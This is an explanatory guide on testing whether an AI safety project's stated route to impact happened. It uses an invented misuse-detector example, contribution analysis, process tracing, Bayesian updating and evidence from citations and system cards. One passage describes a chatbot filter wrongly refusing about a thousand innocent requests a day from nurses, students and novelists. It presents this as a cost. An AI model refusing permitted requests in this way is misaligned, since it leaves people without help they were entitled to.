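# How to check whether an AI safety project's stated route to impact happened

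## What a route to impact is, and three questions to ask of it

Work on AI safety tries to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence could do, whether by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its operators' control. Few of the people doing this work can reduce the harm themselves, since university groups don't operate chatbots with millions of users and think tanks don't pass laws. So when they apply for funding, they describe a series of events in which their work leads other people to act and those actions lower the risk. This is the project's theory of change, or route to impact. A funder can check three years later whether the events happened.

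The term "theory of change" comes from the evaluation of social programmes and foreign aid. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines it as how a project achieves change or expects to, along with its assumptions about what causes what. AI safety researchers have borrowed the phrase. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 expert interviews held in 2023 and early 2024, the interviewer's standard questions included which line of work would reduce the risk most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire.

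A few of those experts disliked the exercise and thought the field already spent too much time on theories of impact. Richard Ngo, who was one of the experts, said he mostly avoids making up such accounts for basic science, because understanding helps "in ways that you can't predict before you understand those things". That is a fair reason not to demand a detailed route from every piece of basic research, but it doesn't apply to a project that stated a route and used it to raise money.

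### One invented project, link by link

Suppose three researchers at a small nonprofit spend a year on a paper about detecting harmful requests. Their detector is a small program that reads a user's messages to a chatbot and estimates how likely the user is to want help with, say, growing a dangerous pathogen. If the score is above a certain level, the chatbot refuses. The one-sentence theory of change in their grant application was that companies will adopt the method, which will make misuse harder. That theory depends on more than the two claims it states.

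| Step | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The team publishes the paper and its code | Output |
| Link 1 | Staff at an AI company read the paper | Contact, on the way to uptake |
| Link 2 | Engineers there build the detector into a product | Uptake |
| Link 3 | The company keeps the detector running | Uptake |
| Link 4 | The product gives fewer harmful answers | Outcome |
| Link 5 | The risk of a catastrophe falls | Final benefit |

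A link is one step in the theory of change, worded so that someone can check whether it happened. "Make misuse harder" is too vague to check as it stands, but "the company keeps the detector running" can be checked once someone adds a product and a date.

An output is something the project itself produced, such as a paper. The OECD notes that outputs are "within the control of the implementing team". Project reports are full of them for that reason, since a team can count its own papers without asking anyone. Uptake is the use of an output by someone who can act on it. An outcome is the change in the world that follows, and the final benefit is the project's ultimate purpose, which here is a lower chance of catastrophe.

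Other writers define these terms differently, so readers should check which meaning a document uses. *Progressing research impact assessment* (Morton 2015) defines uptake as people knowing that the research exists because they have read a briefing or attended a seminar, and use as people acting on the research or passing it on. The invented project achieves uptake at link 1 by that definition, but by the stricter one above it has only gained a reader. The OECD lets outputs include new knowledge or skills that a project's activities produce, so a team could count a well-informed engineer as an output. The narrower meaning of output is safer for checking claims because it includes only what a team can produce by itself.

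The labels also depend on whose project it is. INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), a guide for charities, gives the example of eye operations. A well-performed operation is an output for an organisation that operates on patients, but an outcome for one that trains the surgeons, whose output is the training. In the same way, a working detector is an output for the company's engineers and uptake for the three researchers. Each event needs a label from the point of view of the project under test and should keep it throughout.

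Each link in the chain leads to the next only if certain conditions, called assumptions, hold. Engineers who read the paper will build the detector only if it is fast and cheap enough to run on every request. A running detector will mean fewer harmful answers only if users cannot get past it by rewording. Fewer harmful answers from one product will lower the risk only if the people seeking them do not turn to another product. The grant application's one sentence includes none of these assumptions, though a chain usually breaks at one of them.

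### The usual routes, and the documents they run through

Most routes in AI safety go through a developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. On one common route, developers adopt a practice, such as running a certain test before each release. On another, a project influences policy, and a law or regulation changes what developers must do. The invented project relies on a method being used in deployed systems, where it is applied to users' requests. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* described roughly the same routes when asked how their field might prevent a disaster. Eight stressed technical solutions, seven stressed regulation, and six stressed spreading safety tools and a safety mindset among developers.

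A single organisation may use several routes to impact. Under the heading of adoption, the research group FAR.AI's page *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* lists testing models before release, consulting for developers and building technical skill in governments. Anyone checking a claim that such a group "achieved adoption" would first need to split it into a separate claim for each route.

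A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* covers evaluations that Anthropic ran before releasing the model, and OpenAI calls its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) a "detailed report" of its work to understand and reduce the risks of that model family.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Typically the developer names a level of dangerous capability and says which protections it will add if a model reaches it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its framework, and that the company had strengthened its protections in response. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according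 to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, a name people at first used for all such policies.

### Three questions that one claim can hide

Someone who says that a safety project "had impact" may be answering yes to any or all of three questions: did the link happen, did the project contribute to it, and was the result good on balance? Evidence for one answer seldom settles the others, and the answer to one question can be yes when the answer to the next is no.

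In the detector example, suppose the developer's engineers finished their own detector in March, and the team's paper came out in June. A detector now runs in the product, as the team predicted in its grant application, so that link in the route happened, but the project did not contribute to it.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it released its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 with automated filters designed to detect and block attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. If a team's stated link was "a developer runs a filter of this kind", this is good evidence that the link happened, but no evidence that the team's paper is among the reasons. Several groups could each claim credit for the same filters.

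To have contributed to an outcome, a project must have been one of its causes, though not necessarily the only one, and must have made a difference compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the project. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, a guide to one method for checking this, describes outcomes as the product of a "causal package" that includes the project and other factors. Its example is an evaluation of whether and how two forestry research centres contributed to the spread of sustainable forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. The evaluators interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed mostly through national management standards and the certification criteria that apply to timber companies, and that international charities had also pushed for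 the same changes. This answer is usable, and more exact than "the research had impact", because it identifies how the research contributed. It does not give the centres a percentage of the credit, which BetterEvaluation warns the method cannot supply.

Now suppose the engineers did take the detector from the paper, and say so. That shows the project contributed, but not that the result was good. Say the product receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand. Each day it stops 90 harmful requests and turns away about 1,000 innocent ones, from nurses, toxicology students and novelists. That is about eleven wrong refusals for every right one. If the 90 were serious attempts at mass murder, stopping them would clearly be worth the wrong refusals. If nearly all of them were idle curiosity,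 and the few serious users reworded their requests and got through, the product is worse and hardly anyone is safer. If the detector also reassured managers enough that they cancelled a slower but better safeguard, the project has made things worse because its detector was adopted.

The same thing can happen on the policy route. Suppose an institute drafts a clause that requires developers to report accidents, a legislator's aide copies it into a bill, and the bill passes. If the reporting form is so burdensome that developers stop recording small accidents, regulators will know less than they did before the law.

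In foreign aid evaluation, impact has long included negative and unintended effects as well as the hoped-for ones, as in the definition INTRAC takes from the OECD. In ordinary speech, "impact" and "influence" now suggest good effects. A typical example is the claim in FAR.AI's funding announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, that the group's research "has influenced safety practices at major AI labs". The claim may well be true, and a funding announcement is not the place for an audit. But anyone who wanted to check it would have to ask which practice changed, at which company and when; whether the research was among the reasons; and whether the new practice was an improvement.

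### Why the late links need checking most

A project's staff know much more about the start of their chain than about its end. They have the paper, and may well remember a meeting where a developer's staff asked good questions about it. INTRAC warns against evaluating only what a project delivered, because it "can rarely be assumed" that good delivery brings the change by itself. Its example is a charity that hands out seeds. If the farmers never plant them, there will be no harvest, however well the charity distributed them.

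The arithmetic of a chain makes the point sharper. Suppose each of the five links in the table is 80% likely, given that the one before it held. The chance that all five hold is the product:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So a route made up entirely of likely links fails about two times in three. For the whole route to be 80% likely, each link would have to be about 96% likely. Each figure is conditional on the earlier links having held, so the calculation does not assume that the links are independent.

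Confirming early links raises the chance that the whole chain holds by less than one might expect. Once the team learns that a developer's staff have read the paper, that chance rises from 33% to 41%. If the engineers have also built the detector into a product, the team would naturally announce success, but the chance is still only 51%.

The average likelihood of a chain's links can also be misleading. If four links are each 95% likely and a fifth is 30% likely, the average is 82%, slightly higher than in the first example, yet the whole chain holds only 24% of the time. A checker who has only a week should therefore look for the weakest link. In AI safety this is often a late one, because the project has the least control there.

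These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured such probabilities for AI safety projects in general. They give the chance that this route works, not the chance that the risk falls, which could happen for other reasons. The paper might also help in a way nobody planned, such as by persuading a regulator. A checker should record that as a separate route, with its own links. Otherwise no project could fail the check, because any related good outcome could be counted in place of the planned one.

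### Four verdicts

The checker gives each link one of four verdicts: it happened, it partly happened, it did not happen, or the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the link is "engineers at the developer build the detector into a product". It happened if the developer describes the detector in use in a product. It partly happened if the engineers used the detector in one product when the team had promised all of them, or ran it as a trial for a month; the checker should then say which part is missing. It did not happen if there is positive evidence against the link, such as an engineer's account that the company tested the detector and dropped it.

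A developer may well run a filter that it has never described in public, so the absence of any such detector from its documents is not enough to write "did not happen". *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, reviewed the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Several popular systems, including Midjourney, had no public model card or system card. Among those that had one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety and such material. *Position* notes that missing documentation does not show missing safeguards.

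This kind of silence is not unusual. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Public documents therefore have the least information about the things safety projects hope to change. Silence supports "did not happen" only where the developer would almost certainly have mentioned the thing if it existed, for example in a list that claims to be complete. Otherwise, the evidence is inconclusive.

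That verdict will disappoint both the project and its funder. The project will feel some pressure to report it as better than it is, and a sceptic to report it as worse. It should stand, with a note of what would settle the question, such as a date, a document, or a conversation with the engineer who made the decision. Each verdict also applies to only one link. If four out of five links happened, that does not mean the route mostly worked. For example, if the company switched the detector off after a month, any later fall in harmful answers came from something else.

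## Turning the route into testable claims and weighing the evidence

A verdict on a link means little if the checker worded the link after learning how things turned out, so the wording should come from a document that predates the results. This may be the grant application, the post announcing the project, or the introduction to the team's first paper. These often differ, because people tend to promise more when they are asking for money. Where they do, the checker should use the version the team used to raise money and note the others.

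Some projects never wrote down a route to impact. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne call it ideal to develop a theory of change during planning, but they accept one that an evaluator builds afterwards from project documents, interviews and earlier research. Such a reconstruction can help explain how a project worked, but it is a poor test of whether the project did what it said it would, because the project didn't state that route at the time. A checker who uses one should label it as a reconstruction.

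### Who does what, by when

Suppose the invented detector team applied for its grant in January 2023 and published its paper in June 2024. To make the application's one sentence about impact testable, someone has to add an actor, an action and a deadline for each link, and write down what would count as failure.

| Link | Claim | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By December 2024, an engineer who works on misuse at company A, B or C has read the paper | The misuse teams at all three confirm that they had not come across it |
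| 2 | By June 2025, one of the three has built the detector into a public chatbot | All three confirm that they use another method or none |
| 3 | In June 2026, that company still runs it on every message | The company confirms that it switched the detector off or kept it as a small trial |
| 4 | On a fixed set of harmful requests, some of them reworded, the chatbot answers at least a fifth fewer with the detector on | The drop is smaller than a fifth |

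The fifth link, a lower risk of catastrophe, has no row because no observation by 2026 could show that it had failed. The team can still argue for that link.

Filling in the right-hand column early also shows that most of these failures would come to light only if a company confirmed something, and companies have little reason to answer such questions years later. A team that notices this in 2023 can ask a friendly company to agree to answer one question on a set date. Without that agreement, the verdict will probably be "inconclusive" whether or not the route happened.

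Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, recommend adding a reason to each link, in a clause that starts with "because". Link 2 might become "engineers build in the detector because it catches more harmful requests than their keyword filter for the same money". A checker can then look for the reason as well as the event. If the engineers took the detector because a regulator wanted some filter by the spring and this one was free, the link happened, but the team was wrong about why and shouldn't count on the same thing happening with its next paper. Beach and Raimondo also warn that this work takes a lot of time, and advise evaluators to trace only one or a few key episodes in detail.

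### Restating the route afterwards

Suppose June 2025 passes and none of the three companies has built the detector. The team writes in its final report that its aim was always to inform the industry's thinking about misuse. It reports a success because two thousand people downloaded the paper and an engineer at company B praised it at a workshop. Every fact in the report may be true, but the new aim has no actor, action or deadline. Almost any competent paper on the subject would have met it, even one that changed nothing.

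This can happen even if the team is honest. Suppose ten good things might follow a paper, such as a mention in a policy report or an invitation to speak at a company, and each has a 20% chance of happening even if the paper makes no important difference. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A team that chooses its route after seeing the results will therefore usually find one that seems to have worked.

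Teams sometimes change their plans for good reasons. If company A closed its chatbot in 2024, the team would be right to turn to a regulator instead. The team should then write down a second route with its own date, before any results come in, and the checker should test both routes. The checker should still mark the original link "did not happen" and give the closure as the explanation.

### Contribution analysis

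Contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne introduced in 1999, is an established way to argue that a project helped bring about a link in its route to impact. According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), Mayne at first wanted only to make routine monitoring data more useful to decision-makers. He later developed it into a way to argue about causes where an experiment is impractical or impossible. Many AI safety projects are in that position, because nobody can give a paper to a random half of the world's developers and keep it from the rest.

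Mayne set out six steps. Applied to the detector, they go roughly like this:

1. Set out the question and how sure the answer needs to be. Here the question is whether the paper contributed to company A's detector. A funder renewing a small grant can live with more doubt than one about to spend ten times as much.
2. Develop the theory of change, with its assumptions and risks, and list the other things that could have produced the same result. For the detector these include the company's own researchers, somebody else's paper and pressure from a regulator.
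3. Gather the evidence that already exists, such as the company's published documents and earlier research on how companies choose safeguards.
4. Assemble the "contribution story", which is the best case that the project helped, and look for its weak points.
5. Collect new evidence where the story is weakest. One conversation with the engineer who chose the design is worth more than a survey of a hundred readers.
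6. Revise the story, and go back for more evidence if it is still weak.

TASO, a British organisation that studies access to higher education, advises evaluators to treat this as a continuing process and add new evidence as it emerges. That suits people who want to understand a project, but it also gives them repeated chances to rewrite the theory of change. A checker should keep the dated original unchanged in a separate file.

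These steps rest on the idea of a causal package, which the Congo Basin forestry evaluation also used. Befani and Mayne explain it through what philosophers call an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient combination. The detector paper was insufficient because putting a filter into a chatbot also took a manager who worried about misuse, two free engineers and some spare computing power. The paper is a contributory cause if that combination was enough to produce the filter and would have failed without the paper. The combination is "unnecessary" because a different one, perhaps built around the company's own research, might also have produced a filter. A paper can therefore be an essential part of the package that produced a filter even if another package would otherwise have produced one. To judge how much difference the paper made, evaluators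 have to estimate the counterfactual, ideally with a comparison group.

Befani and Mayne give four conditions for claiming a contribution:

- **Plausibility:** the theory of change made sense, in the light of existing research, and the main people involved supported it.
- **Fidelity:** the team did what it said it would do. If it promised working code and released only a description, an engineer's working detector is harder to credit to the project.
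- **A verified theory of change:** the expected events occurred and the assumptions held.
- **Other influences accounted for:** the evaluator has looked at each of the other possible causes and either ruled it out or given it a place in the package.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in AI safety, because an evaluator can account only for influences she knows about. A developer's internal research is a likely alternative explanation for any change credited to an outside paper, and outsiders may not be able to see most of that research. Verifying that each step in the chain happened also doesn't establish that one step caused the next. An engineer may read a paper in July and build a similar detector in September without the paper having led her to build it.

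Mayne's approach, contribution analysis, has no rules for judging how strong a piece of evidence is, which is why Befani and Mayne combine it with process tracing. The lack of rules also makes the quality of contribution analyses harder to judge. According to the World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, evaluators now apply the approach in so many ways that people are unsure which claims it supports and how to assess its quality. Nielsen and Lemire searched ten evaluation journals for 2001 to 2023 and found 202 articles, of which only 33 explicitly applied or discussed the approach. They call for quality standards and more published applications. They also quote two experienced users, Delahais and Toulemonde, who said they could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues" in one evaluation, so a checker with a five-link chain should probably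 pick one or two links to analyze.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces that each rival explanation would have left. Political scientists developed it to explain single events such as wars. The researcher judges how expected and how distinctive each piece of evidence is. Evidence is expected if she would be likely to find it if the claim were true, and distinctive if she would be unlikely to find it if the claim were false.

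Combining the two gives four tests, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out along with what follows from passing or failing each.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is neither strongly expected nor distinctive, such as an engineer from the company attending the team's talk. Finding it makes the claim slightly more believable, and not finding it makes the claim slightly less believable.

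A hoop test looks for evidence that should exist if a claim is true but could easily exist even if it is false. A claim that fails the test is rejected, but many false claims pass. Befani and Mayne illustrate this with a hypothetical programme that trains teachers to support girls' education, after which the girls' test scores rise. If the training was responsible, many teachers must have received it, and the girls should not be complaining widely about their teaching. Neither fact would prove that the training worked, but if either were missing, the evaluator would turn to other explanations, such as that a local garment factory closed and gave the girls more time to study. The evaluator can apply a hoop test to that explanation too, and rule it out if no factory closed.

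A smoking gun is evidence that is distinctive but not strongly expected. An example is a dated design document at the company that cites the team's paper as its source. Few true claims will have such a document behind them, because engineers don't always write down where an idea came from, but hardly any false claims will. Doubly decisive evidence, which checkers seldom get, is both distinctive and expected. For example, if the company kept a complete log of the source of every safeguard, an entry for the paper would confirm the claim and the absence of one would refute it.

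Beach and Raimondo call expected evidence "need to find" and distinctive evidence "love to find". Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, uses "hate-not-to-see" for evidence whose absence rules out a theory.

The names make the boundaries sound sharper than they are, and in a note that accompanies his article from 2019, Collier recommends later work that treats both dimensions as continuous. One continuous measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, a ratio well above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio near 0 counts heavily against it. The probabilities below are invented.

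| Test | Evidence | Probability if the paper shaped the detector | Probability if it did not | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | An engineer attended the team's talk | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | The company settled its design after the paper came out | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | A dated design document names the paper as a source | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
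| Doubly decisive | A complete log of sources names the paper | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

The last column helps with a disagreement between the textbooks about what missing evidence shows. In Beach and Raimondo's scheme, failing to find love-to-find evidence that was never expected does not count against a claim at all. For Collier, a missing smoking gun weakens the claim somewhat. Collier is right if the checker searched the place where the document would have been, since the ratio is then 0.71. If the company refused to open its files, the checker would have found nothing whether or not the paper mattered, so the ratio is 1 and her opinion should not change.

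### Did the paper shape the detector?

Suppose company A now runs a detector, and the checker is testing the claim that the team's paper shaped it. Before looking at the evidence, the checker gives the claim a probability of 0.3, called the prior. This number is only a judgement, based on three facts: the paper's method does the same job as the detector, the company has its own researchers, and other people have published similar ideas.

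She first finds that the company cites the paper in its system card. She puts the probability of a citation at 0.6 if the paper shaped the detector, since companies often leave sources out, and at 0.2 if it did not, since staff also cite work out of courtesy or to show that their approach is respectable.

It helps to picture 100 companies in this position. The paper influenced 30 of them, and 18 of those cite it. It did not influence the other 70, but 14 of those cite it anyway. So 32 companies cite the paper, and in 18 of them it really had an influence:

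0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14) ≈ 0.56

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability based on evidence. The citation has moved the claim from unlikely to slightly more likely than not. A team would usually treat being cited by a major developer as considerably stronger evidence than that.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, and the citation's likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, so the new odds are 9 to 7. The checker then obtains the dated design document that names the paper, whose likelihood ratio is 30. The odds become 270 to 7, and the probability rises to 0.97.

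Suppose that instead of this document she finds proof that the company settled its design before the paper came out. The claim has then failed a hoop test. If the paper shaped the detector, she gives this finding a probability of 0.02 rather than zero, because the engineers might have seen a draft. If the paper had no influence, she gives it 0.5, because the company was as likely to have settled its design before publication as after. The likelihood ratio is 0.04, which lowers the odds that the paper shaped the detector from 9:7 to 0.36:7, and the probability from 0.56 to 0.05. The system card still cites the paper, but probably as a courtesy.

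Readers who distrust the prior can try their own. A sceptic who began at 0.1 would reach 0.25 after the citation and 0.91 after the design document, while an enthusiast who began at 0.5 would reach 0.75 and then 0.99. After the citation alone, they still disagree about whether the claim is probably true, but after the design document they nearly agree. So spending a week looking for one distinctive document is usually better than arguing about the prior.

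### When the ratios may not be multiplied

Multiplying ratios to get from 9:7 to 270:7 is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both if the claim is true and if it is false. If they aren't, the checker has to estimate each new probability given the evidence already found.

The worst case is when one piece of evidence copies another. Suppose a press officer at the company writes a blog post that repeats the citation from the system card. On its own, the post might have a ratio of 3. Applying that ratio would raise the probability from 0.56 to 0.79, but the checker would have learned nothing, because the press officer would have copied the citation whether or not it was a courtesy. The correct ratio for the post is about 1. Testimony can have the same problem. Beach and Raimondo give the example of two colleagues who describe events in the same way. They may be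 independent witnesses, or they may have agreed on their answers. In AI safety, an engineer's memory of where an idea came from could even be based on the team's own impact report.

Partial dependence is harder to spot. A company that cites papers out of courtesy in its system card may well do the same in its design documents. Once the system card cites the paper, the chance of an empty mention in the design document might be 0.05 instead of 0.01. The document's ratio then falls from 30 to 6, and the final probability from 0.97 to 0.89. The probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false deserves the most thought, because when it is this small, an error of a few hundredths changes the ratio several times over.

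Evidence can also mislead when somebody has selected it. If the team chose which emails to hand over, the checker would see favourable ones whether or not the route to impact happened. Befani and Mayne make a similar point about people with a stake in a project: their praise is weak evidence because they will probably praise the project whether it succeeded or failed.

### Tracing influence on a real reform

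Evaluators have used these methods on real claims of influence. IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017) describes a study in Uganda, on which Befani advised, of whether a conservation group had influenced the national wildlife authority's policy on sharing the fee for mountain gorilla permits. Drawing on that work, *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) suggests that evaluators should establish whether "a clearly-defined process of change" took place, instead of trying to measure a project's net effect.

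Beach and Raimondo describe a case in which the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group wanted to know whether the Bank's data and advice had made policy more coherent in a middle-income country. They leave the country unnamed because its government was sensitive about outside interference. The Bank had written a large diagnostic report on the country's problems, and some years later the government published a reform plan.

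The evaluators began with a timeline and then looked for the obstacles that the Bank's ideas must have overcome. The first was that officials saw no general problem to fix. That changed when the Bank included intangible capital in its figures for national wealth and the country ranked unexpectedly well against its neighbours. Its leaders then began discussing how to make better use of its people and institutions.

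The government then asked both the Bank and a domestic think tank for a diagnosis, and some early evidence suggested that the think tank's ideas had mattered more. To find out where those ideas came from, the evaluators compared the think tank's older publications, successive drafts of the Bank's report and the think tank's final report to the government. Many of the ideas in the think tank's final report appeared in early Bank drafts but not in its older publications. Bank staff had been meeting the think tank's experts about once a month.

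They needed to find some overlap between the reform plan itself and the Bank's ideas, since finding none would have disproved the claim. Stronger evidence would be particular wording or an unusual combination of ideas that the Bank had used first and nobody else had proposed. They report fairly strong evidence of this kind. They also found a speech in which the head of state cited the Bank as a reason for changing course, which they had not expected in such a sensitive country.

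The evidence was incomplete. The officials who advised the head of state never gave an interview. The think tank answered written questions with a short and mostly vague statement, and the Bank's staff had forgotten the details of what people said. The evaluators also found nothing to confirm one step in their theory, that the think tank's experts had come to feel the ideas were their own. They still concluded that the Bank's work "very probably" had its influence in the way they described.

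That seems reasonable on the documents alone, though the case was favourable. The Bank's own evaluation group did the work, and it chose the country partly because the Bank appeared to have succeeded there. The two evaluators also discovered the think-tank route halfway through and added it to their theory. Researchers who want to know how influence works should do that, and the evaluators tested the new route against documents that could have refuted it. But if the Bank had promised in advance that its ideas would reach ministers directly, a checker would still have to judge separately whether they did.

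### The argument over the arithmetic

Political scientists disagree about whether formally applying Bayes' theorem improves process tracing. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, examined four claims its supporters make: that researchers can draw causal conclusions while still revising their theories, that the order of the evidence doesn't matter, that researchers can deal fully with rival explanations, and that the method prevents after-the-fact theorising and confirmation bias. She found it a useful framework for revising theories, but concluded that on many counts it currently "introduces more bias than it corrects for".

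Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied with a much more favourable view in *Understanding Bayesianism*. Part of the dispute was about how to treat explanations that can both be true. Bayes' theorem works only on a list of explanations of which exactly one is true, yet a paper and a company's own research can both shape a detector. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield solve this by writing each combination as a separate explanation. For the detector, these are the paper alone, the internal research alone, both together and neither.

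Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, accepted that this cleared something up, then tried the method on an invented murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene, Bertrand has a receipt from an out-of-town restaurant, and the victim's phone has a voice mail from Bertrand asking for some papers to be dropped off near the place of the murder. Starting from equal priors and using probabilities she considered fairly conservative, Zaks arrived at a 92% chance that Bertrand had lured the victim there for Adam to kill, even though nothing in the evidence connected the two men. She objected that a researcher could follow the instructions carefully and become very confident on very thin evidence.

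Her warning is fair, and it applies to anyone who quotes 0.97 for a detector paper. But her figures also let readers see how she reached 92%. The car and the receipt are equally probable whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand's help, so the choice between those explanations depends entirely on the voice mail. She gave the voice mail a probability of 0.6 if they colluded and 0.05 if Adam acted alone. Bertrand had business with the victim, though, and might well have called anyway. Raising the 0.05 to 0.3 lowers the probability of collusion to 67%. Readers could not make this check if an evaluator had written only that the evidence "strongly suggests" collusion.

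The methodologists also differ on how to present the answer. Befani wants explicit levels of confidence, which evaluators can express in phrases tied to probability ranges. Beach and Raimondo use a similar scale of phrases, adapted from one the CIA used in 1968, but advise leaving the numbers out of final reports unless they can be quantified meaningfully. On their scale, the detector claim is "somewhat more likely than not" after the citation and "almost certainly" true after the design document. The report should lead with the phrase, since a figure like 0.97 looks like a measurement, and put the estimates behind it in an appendix. The checker should write down those estimates before opening the files, because it is hard to judge how surprising a document would have been after reading it.

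## Where the evidence comes from and what it leaves out

A checker needs to know why people cite papers before she can estimate how likely a citation would be if the paper had no influence, and the same applies to every other record she uses. The people who write these records don't set out to document who influenced whom. Academics cite earlier work partly to satisfy reviewers, developers write system cards partly to reassure customers and regulators, and project teams write impact reports partly to win their next grant.

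### What each kind of record can support

If an engineer at a company cites the detector team's paper, that is good evidence for link 1, that somebody there came across it. It is much weaker evidence for link 2, because people also cite papers they have only skimmed or decided not to use. Medical researchers face a similar problem, since a review of the evidence can cite a clinical trial but exclude its results. *Impact of investigator initiated trials and industry sponsored trials on medical practice* describes a study that follows trials from the funding application to their effect on practice, in which the researchers check whether later reviews included a trial's results. For the detector, the closest equivalent would be a citation next to the words "we implemented".

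Citation counts also favour developers' own papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, with help from an OpenAI model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the universities. Across all the generative AI papers, the companies averaged 78 citations a paper and the universities 22.

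Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. Some of the gap may come from better or more useful research, but money and habit probably matter too. A funder who uses citations to rank a university project against a developer's project is therefore partly measuring who paid for the research.

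A citation count can miss the most important paper. Strauss and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, seems to be absent from their data. The OpenAI papers they did count had 17,709 citations in total, so including this one would have raised that figure by nearly three-quarters. Ideas also spread without being cited. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between companies and universities, but they point out that academics constantly move to company research groups and back. An engineer who learned a method during her doctorate may use it at work without citing anyone.

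A system card is better evidence for link 2. If it describes a detector running in a product, the developer has made a public statement that journalists and regulators can hold it to. But the card may not identify whose design the detector follows, and Strauss and colleagues describe the information in such documents as limited and high-level. The card also describes the product at release, so it cannot show that the detector was still running a year later. To establish that, the checker needs the cards for later models or the company's safety framework. She should keep dated copies of the framework because companies edit these documents.

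Code can leave firmer evidence. If a company's public code lists the team's software among the packages it needs, somebody there has built something that depends on it. Common open-source licences also require anyone who passes the code on to keep the original copyright notice, but outsiders never see that notice if a company only runs the detector on its own servers. Download counts overstate use, because automated systems can fetch the same package every time they test a program, and one student may account for a thousand downloads.

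Official records, such as bills, hearing transcripts and responses to consultations, are public and dated. They can establish that a clause became law and that the team had proposed it beforehand, but they leave out the phone calls and private drafts in between. They are also better at showing influence that changed a policy than influence that kept it the same. *The impact paradox* (2026), an evaluation of publicly funded British research on intellectual disability, points out that an excellent study may leave clinical guidelines unchanged because it supports them as they stand. Similarly, if a safety team persuaded a legislator not to delete a clause, the finished law would not show that the clause had been at risk.

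Staff testimony is usually the best evidence that one link led to the next, because only people can give reasons, but it is hard to get. *The impact paradox* reports that only 25% of project leads replied to its evaluators despite several emails, even though they were researchers being asked about their own work. An engineer at a developer has less reason to reply and may have signed an agreement not to.

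A project's own impact report is reliable mainly for outputs. For later links in the route to impact, it works best as a list of names and dates to follow up. *An impact review of a Western Australian research translation program* relied on investigators' final reports and could assess only 33 of 59 projects. The reviewers warned that investigators may have overstated good results, and that those who felt they had failed may not have bothered to finish their reports. Surveys of a training programme's former participants can be biased in the same ways.

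### Why public silence proves little

Suppose a checker thinks there is a 30% chance that company B runs the team's detector, and that a company running it would say so in public 30% of the time. She searches everything the company has published and finds no mention of it. Out of 100 companies in this position, 30 run the detector, and 21 of those don't mention it. The 70 that don't run it have nothing to mention, so 21 of the 91 silent companies run the detector. The search therefore lowers her estimate from 30% to 23%. If companies running the detector said so 95% of the time, the same silence would lower her estimate to 2%.

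How much we can infer from developers' silence depends on how open they are, and they are not very open in this area. Chatbot companies widely use software that filters requests and answers, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database, so someone relying on the research literature would think that hardly anyone used filters.

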